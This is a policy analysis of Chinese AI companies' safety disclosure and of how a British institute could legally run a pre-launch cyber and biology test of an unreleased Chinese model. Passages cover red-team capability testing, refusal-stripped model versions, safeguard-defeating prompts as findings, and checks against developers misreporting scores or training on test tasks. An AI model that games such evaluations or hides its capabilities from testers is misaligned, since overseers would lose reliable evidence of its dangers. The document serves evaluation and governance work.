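The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine leading AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, outside tests, news reports and a 35-question survey, and seven experts graded it. The table gives the Chinese companies' grades beside those of the highest and lowest scorers.

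| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall (score out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) |

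DeepSeek's grade had fallen from a D in the previous edition and Z.ai's from a D to a D-, while Alibaba's hadn't changed. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any safety leadership of their own. Moonshot was not graded, and the evidence predates everything DeepSeek published in the autumn.

The institute penalises companies that ignore its survey, but only slightly. Answering it is one of ten indicators under information sharing, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give it. A company that doesn't answer can also lose marks indirectly, because its answers might have filled gaps in the public record. Z.ai answered and Alibaba didn't, yet both got a D for information sharing and their overall scores are almost identical, though Z.ai might have scored lower without its answers.

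Some other indicators also favour companies that deal with Western institutions. Reviewers consider whether a company reports to the G7, has signed the EU's code of practice and has kept the Seoul commitments. To limit the bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each area. The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where much of the evidence comes from testing models directly. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta there, which suggests that missing documents explain much of their low overall grades.

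SemiAnalysis searched for published safety results instead of using a questionnaire. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the 857 models, according to China Economic Review. A company that tested every model thoroughly but kept the results private would therefore score zero. The count may also exaggerate the problem. The nine companies released a model about every two and a half days on average, so many of the 857 were probably minor versions that didn't need their own tests for biological weapons risk.

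Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that avoids both problems by testing frontier models itself, using the same tests whether or not a developer answers its emails. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These results are better evidence of how dangerous the models are than the institute's grades are, but they don't measure how open the developers are.

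### Why publish the model but not its hacking scores?

A company that releases a model's weights but withholds its test scores doesn't keep the model's abilities secret for long, because anyone with enough computers can measure them. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability without even needing its weights.

The commercial reasons are easier to see. Free weights attract developers, who build products on the model and may later pay for the company's other services. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argues that open models also help Chinese industry by making AI cheap to use in factories, logistics and robots. A table showing that the same model can write working cyberattacks would attract few of these customers, and might prompt an official to contact the company.

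Chinese developers also have no general duty at home to publish dangerous-capability results. They file safety tests with the CAC, but those mostly cover other risks. Western companies' behaviour suggests that such a duty would increase disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. xAI had a framework even though the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

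Legal risk alone doesn't explain why some Chinese developers disclose little, because the same secrecy and espionage laws apply to all of them and some publish much more than others. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory presumably has more secrets to protect than a chatbot start-up, yet it published its risk evaluations in 2025. It may also find it easier to ask officials what is allowed, so its example doesn't prove that a private company would feel equally safe. Companies not subject to Chinese secrecy law can also score poorly in the Index, where the French company Mistral came last.

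The law probably matters more before a model launches, when its score on a hacking test could still count as intelligence. SemiAnalysis found that companies rarely published safety results by the time they launched a model. Legal caution could explain this, but so could a rush to beat rivals.

Money and staff are also short. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, says Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people there argued that American limits on computing power can make safety worse. This is plausible, since a laboratory with too few chips must choose between testing its current model and training the next one. But the argument also suits people who want the limits lifted, and it applies less to Alibaba, which has its own cloud business.

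China has more safety researchers than the companies' reports suggest, but many work outside those companies. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The research groups are concentrated at universities. A developer with a small safety team can hire outsiders, as DeepSeek did.

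Companies may also do more testing than they publish. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the academy recruits companies through the AI industry alliance. Participating companies get advice and official goodwill without having to publish a report under their own names.

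Competition has so far discouraged companies from publishing test results, because the only company to admit that its model can help hackers looks worse than rivals that say nothing. The assessment DeepSeek commissioned may weaken the incentive to stay silent. It includes public comparisons with Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so those companies may now prefer to publish their own tests.

The gap exists mostly because companies have no duty to disclose and no commercial reward for doing so. This explains why rich and poor companies alike stay silent, and why companies in France do much the same. Legal risk probably widens the gap for unreleased models and for any test involving a state body.

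### After October 2026

The new export registration requirement did not visibly reduce publication. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash-1017 the day after it took effect, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had both reportedly registered within a week. On 29 October, Concordia AI wrote that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

DeepSeek then published more about safety than it had before, with the outside assessment in November and the risk policy a week later. Thorbecke (2026) argued in a 1 December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

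The government's updated safety framework, which came out in September, and the bad publicity from Anthropic's allegations are more likely influences on this than the registration rule. The rule doesn't require safety results, and the model in the assessment apparently dates from August, so DeepSeek may well have planned the test before anyone outside government had seen the rule.

DeepSeek is only one company, and others have taken safety measures. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages by early September, and Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use in cyberattacks by late October, according to Concordia AI. Neither measure is a published test result. SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, a month before registration began, and nobody has published a comparable count since.

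This evidence suggests that the rules have only loosely constrained what companies disclose about released models. Chinese developers have published weights, training methods and, in DeepSeek's case, unflattering safety results that anyone abroad can read. The effect on unreleased models is much harder to judge, because a report that a company's lawyers stopped would leave no public trace. DeepSeek's results were also easier to publish because its model trailed the leaders in every area tested. A Chinese company whose model was the best in the world at breaking into computer networks would have far more reason to ask an official before publishing the score.

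## How could a joint safety test be carried out under these rules?

A Chinese developer could probably let a foreign institute test an unreleased model without breaking Chinese law, as long as the model stays on servers in China and both sides limit what the testers take away. No foreign institute is publicly known to have done this, so nobody can be sure how officials would react.

Suppose a private developer in Beijing plans to launch a model with 3 trillion parameters in twelve weeks, first as an online service and later as open weights. Britain's AI Security Institute wants to find out before the launch whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The developer has no government clients, used no core or important data in training, and ran its own safety tests without help from any state body.

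### First contact and the meeting

No published rule stops the developer from answering the institute's email. The institute can't compel an answer, so the developer probably doesn't need the approval that Chinese law requires before a company gives data to a foreign court or law enforcement body.

The developer has to decide whether to tell its own government. The CAC must accept the model's filing before the model can launch in China, so it would be unwise to take the regulator by surprise. But if the developer asks whether it may work with the British, an official who gains nothing by agreeing may refuse. The developer would do better to ask MOFCOM whether giving a foreign tester online access requires export registration, because that question is narrow and the ministry has already answered most of it publicly.

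The developer could also quote MOFCOM's spokesperson, who said in October 2026 that China favours working with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. To protect itself politically, it could ask the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry institute that organises domestic safety pledges, to join the first call.

The meeting should take place by video, because senior AI staff reportedly need approval to travel. The two sides should then sign a short agreement on who may publish what, and what each will do if a court or regulator demands the results.

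### Describing the model

The testers need to know how to use the model, how much text it can handle and what safeguards surround it, but not how the developer trained it. Explaining unpublished training methods could require export registration.

Beijing's list of important data covers some data about foundation models, which is another reason to keep the description short. The developer can lower the risk by sharing only what it plans to publish in its technical report a few weeks later.

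### Access

The institute should use the model online. By MOFCOM's reasoning, that isn't an export, so the developer needs no registration now and would need no licence under the draft.

Running the model on the institute's own computers would be much riskier. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories were asking for guidance on whether the rules cover foreign-owned servers abroad. If the draft takes effect and officials require an ordinary licence, getting one could take nine of the twelve weeks.

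For the cyber tests, the model needs software that lets it run commands and use tools. The institute should supply this software itself, because the draft would also restrict advanced agent technology. According to Token Runner, the thresholds are a task broken into 20 steps, 60 agents running at once and 200 tools in use.

The testers may also want a version without the trained refusals. The developer can offer this online too, but should limit access to named testers for a fixed period.

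### Test material

The institute's questions are themselves a risk, because everything the testers type reaches the developer's servers, which Chinese officials could later inspect. The institute should therefore use biology questions that measure relevant skills without describing a weapon, and save its most dangerous questions until it can run them privately on the released weights.

The model's answers might themselves be subject to controls. MOFCOM's exemption for online use covers large-model technology, but Announcement No. 48 also proposes controls on technology related to pathogenic microorganisms. It is unclear whether the exemption would apply if the model explained a listed laboratory technique to someone in London. The ministry probably didn't intend to control chatbot answers, since any foreign user could ask the same question. Testing the model with multiple-choice questions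 would avoid most of this problem.

For the cyber tests, the institute should build practice networks in Britain that run programs written for the test or software whose flaws suppliers have already fixed. If the model attacked current software, it might find a flaw that nobody knew about. The developer's logs would then contain an undisclosed vulnerability that the developer couldn't safely share with the testers.

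The testers should write all the prompts themselves. Invented prompts contain no real users' personal information, so the developer wouldn't need a data export contract.

### Results

Online testing has a legal advantage because the developer doesn't have to send the testers a file of results. The testers work out the scores in London. State security officers could still argue that the developer knowingly helped foreigners obtain intelligence, which in Chinese criminal law can include unclassified information.

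It is unclear whether detailed results from cyber tests count as controlled technology. A score doesn't fit the draft's entries on finding software flaws or generating malicious code, but a full transcript comes closer because it may show another team how to make a model find flaws.

MOFCOM's spokesperson said that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls, and the developer could argue that an attack program written by the model is such a product. The ministry was more likely thinking of solar panels and medicines, though, so the developer shouldn't rely on this argument.

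| Result | Likely legal position | Safer way to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Total score on practice tasks | Probably not technology or a vulnerability; could count as intelligence before launch | Report a broad band, such as "no better than Kimi K3" |
| Transcript of an attack on a practice network | Uncertain under the draft catalogue | Keep it at the institute and publish a summary |
| Prompt that defeats the model's safeguards | Possibly a flaw in the developer's own product | Tell the developer, which may have to report it to MIIT within two days |
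| New flaw in real software | Undisclosed vulnerability | Tell only the supplier until a fix is public |
| Successful attack on a real Chinese system | Very likely intelligence, and probably a crime | Never test on one |

A high score on the cyber test would be much more sensitive than a low one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. If the Beijing model turned out to have similar abilities, an official might well consider its score a matter of national security. The developer should run a rough version of the test privately before inviting anyone, and get legal advice if the score is exceptionally high.

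### Publication

The institute should publish on launch day or later, when anyone can measure the model's abilities, which weakens the argument that the scores are secret. It should leave out working attacks. The agreement could give the developer ten working days to check the draft for secrets and unfixed flaws, but no veto over the findings. DeepSeek reportedly had no veto over Concordia AI's assessment, though Concordia is a Chinese tester.

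The two sides also need to decide beforehand what happens if the model does badly. The institute is part of the British government and will want to warn ministers, so the developer should assume that a bad result will spread beyond the institute. The institute should also expect the developer to tell Beijing.

### Four ways to run the test

Besides online access, the developer could have a Chinese institute do the testing, or the two sides could run the same test separately and exchange scores. The British could also wait until the model is public. The ratings below are judgments about this case and assume that the developer eventually publishes the weights.

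| Arrangement | What it reveals to foreigners | Permission needed | Trust in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online access from Britain | Medium: abilities and weak safeguards, but no weights or training methods | No export licence or registration by MOFCOM's reasoning; informal clearance advisable | Fairly high |
| Testing by a Chinese institute | Low: whatever the report contains | None for the test itself; secrecy review if a state body takes part | Medium, if the British choose the questions |
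| Separate runs, scores exchanged | Very low: a few numbers | No specific permit for scores; intelligence risk remains | Low before launch, higher afterwards |
| Testing after release | High: everything in the published weights | None | High, but too late to stop the release |

**Online access.** The main weakness is that the testers can't see which model is answering. Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, which illustrates the risk whether or not the allegation is true. As a partial safeguard, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights before the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Once the weights are public, the institute can check that they match the hash and ask some of the questions again.

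**A Chinese institute** can work beside the developer's engineers and inspect the model's internal workings without sending anything abroad. But it might not normally run the tests the British want. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Chinese evaluations focused less on abilities relevant to national security and more on politically sensitive content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a new state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations, among other concerns.

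A ministry institute offers more political protection than a private group such as Concordia AI, which can't reassure a nervous official. But the ministry institute's own part of the results could become secret, which is less likely with a private group.

The two sides could run the tests separately. The British could first run 200 cyber tasks on the developer's previous model, whose weights are public, while the developer ran the same tasks on it in Beijing. If the scores matched, the developer could then test the new model and report the result.

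Small differences between scores wouldn't prove cheating. If a model solves about 30 percent of 200 tasks, chance typically moves each score by about 3.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200). Without cheating, two scores would fall within about 9 points of each other 19 times out of 20. A gap of 20 points would need an explanation other than chance.

The method's obvious weakness is that the developer could run the old model honestly and misreport the new one's results, or train the new model on the tasks. The British can check once the weights are released, and a developer that expects this has a good reason to tell the truth.

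*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and foreign researchers, groups ways of checking such claims into oversight, proof and infrastructure. A British observer in the Beijing test room would be a form of oversight, and the hash would be a simple step towards proof. The paper stresses that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

**After the online launch.** The Beijing developer plans to launch its model online before releasing the weights. If it left six weeks between the two stages, the institute could test the public service without special permission, and the developer could still withhold the weights if the results were bad. British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 during a similar gap.

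The best plan here is to run the cyber tests and the milder biology questions through online access to the unreleased model, then test the hardest biology questions privately on the released weights. If the developer's lawyers refuse online access, the six-week gap is the next best choice. Separate runs are a poor substitute for either, but would be a sensible first project for two organisations that have never worked together.

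### Has anyone done this before?

The closest precedents are joint exercises by an international network of government testing bodies. China is not a member of the network, which consists of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same nine participants returned for a third exercise, published in July 2025, which tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information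 and hacking ability. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States did not take part in the third exercise and found no later published exercise.

These exercises mainly aimed to improve test methods, and none is known to have involved an unreleased model. Still, they show that partners can divide up the work. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), only three members ran the cyber tests. A Chinese institute could similarly contribute, for instance by writing Chinese-language questions and comparing scores, without giving anyone access to a Chinese company's model.

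The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has at least done red-teaming with Singapore. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a Singaporean challenge in which people from nine countries tested models for cultural bias in nine languages. Bias is a much easier subject to share than hacking, because a biased answer about Malaysian wedding customs, for example, has no military use.

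Academic cooperation is common too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. But professors can write a paper about a public model, while a pre-launch test requires a company to give testers access to its product.

Companies hesitate to run joint safety tests even when Chinese law is not an obstacle. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, came close to an agreement earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not reach one.

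### Would a safety exemption help?

No Chinese ministry is publicly known to have proposed an exemption for safety information, but MOFCOM included similar exemptions in its October 2025 controls on rare-earth technology (MOFCOM, 2025). Those controls exempted technology that was already public, technology used in basic scientific research, and whatever an ordinary patent application requires. Companies that were unsure could ask the ministry. According to Zhong (2026), in *Ministry*, China suspended the controls after trade talks with Washington. The text is therefore more useful as a drafting model than as evidence of how an exemption works in practice.

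An AI version could let developers share test scores, test methods and general descriptions of safeguards with named institutes under a written agreement. It would exclude weights, training code, working attacks and instructions for making weapons. Automatic licences for safety testing, a more modest change, would help if the British needed the weights, but would make little difference to sharing scores, which mostly aren't technology.

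One objection to the exemption is that a developer could use it to pass on valuable technology and call it safety work. Limiting it to a few kinds of information and a list of approved institutes would prevent most of this. Joint testing would also show foreign governments which Chinese models are best at hacking. This objection is much stronger for a model that the developer never intends to release, because if a model is about to go on sale, those governments would find out within weeks anyway.

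Some Western researchers would also avoid these subjects. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* advised limiting discussions of testing to commercial product safety and avoiding national security. That was reasonable advice in 2025, but the two governments' talks have since covered AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity despite deep mistrust. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that Beijing published its export draft while the government talks were making progress. Officials evidently think they can discuss dangerous AI with a rival while tightening control of the technology.

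A badly written exemption could also leave developers worse off. The rare-earth rule exempted public technology, but the same article penalised anyone who published controlled technology without a licence. Chinese developers now publish safety results without asking permission. If officials had a list of permitted disclosures, they might treat everything else as forbidden. The exemption should therefore state that it doesn't restrict anything already lawful.

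The hardest problem is that MOFCOM can only waive its own rules. A developer worried about the British test mostly fears that state security officers might treat a hacking score as intelligence, and a trade exemption wouldn't bind those officers. The State Council could issue a broader rule if the security agencies agreed, but they have little reason to give up their discretion.

A quicker improvement would be to let companies with no classified work request the secrecy administration's 10-day classification rulings. If the government also made those rulings binding on investigators, the Beijing developer could find out whether its scores were safe to share and still have ten of its twelve weeks left.
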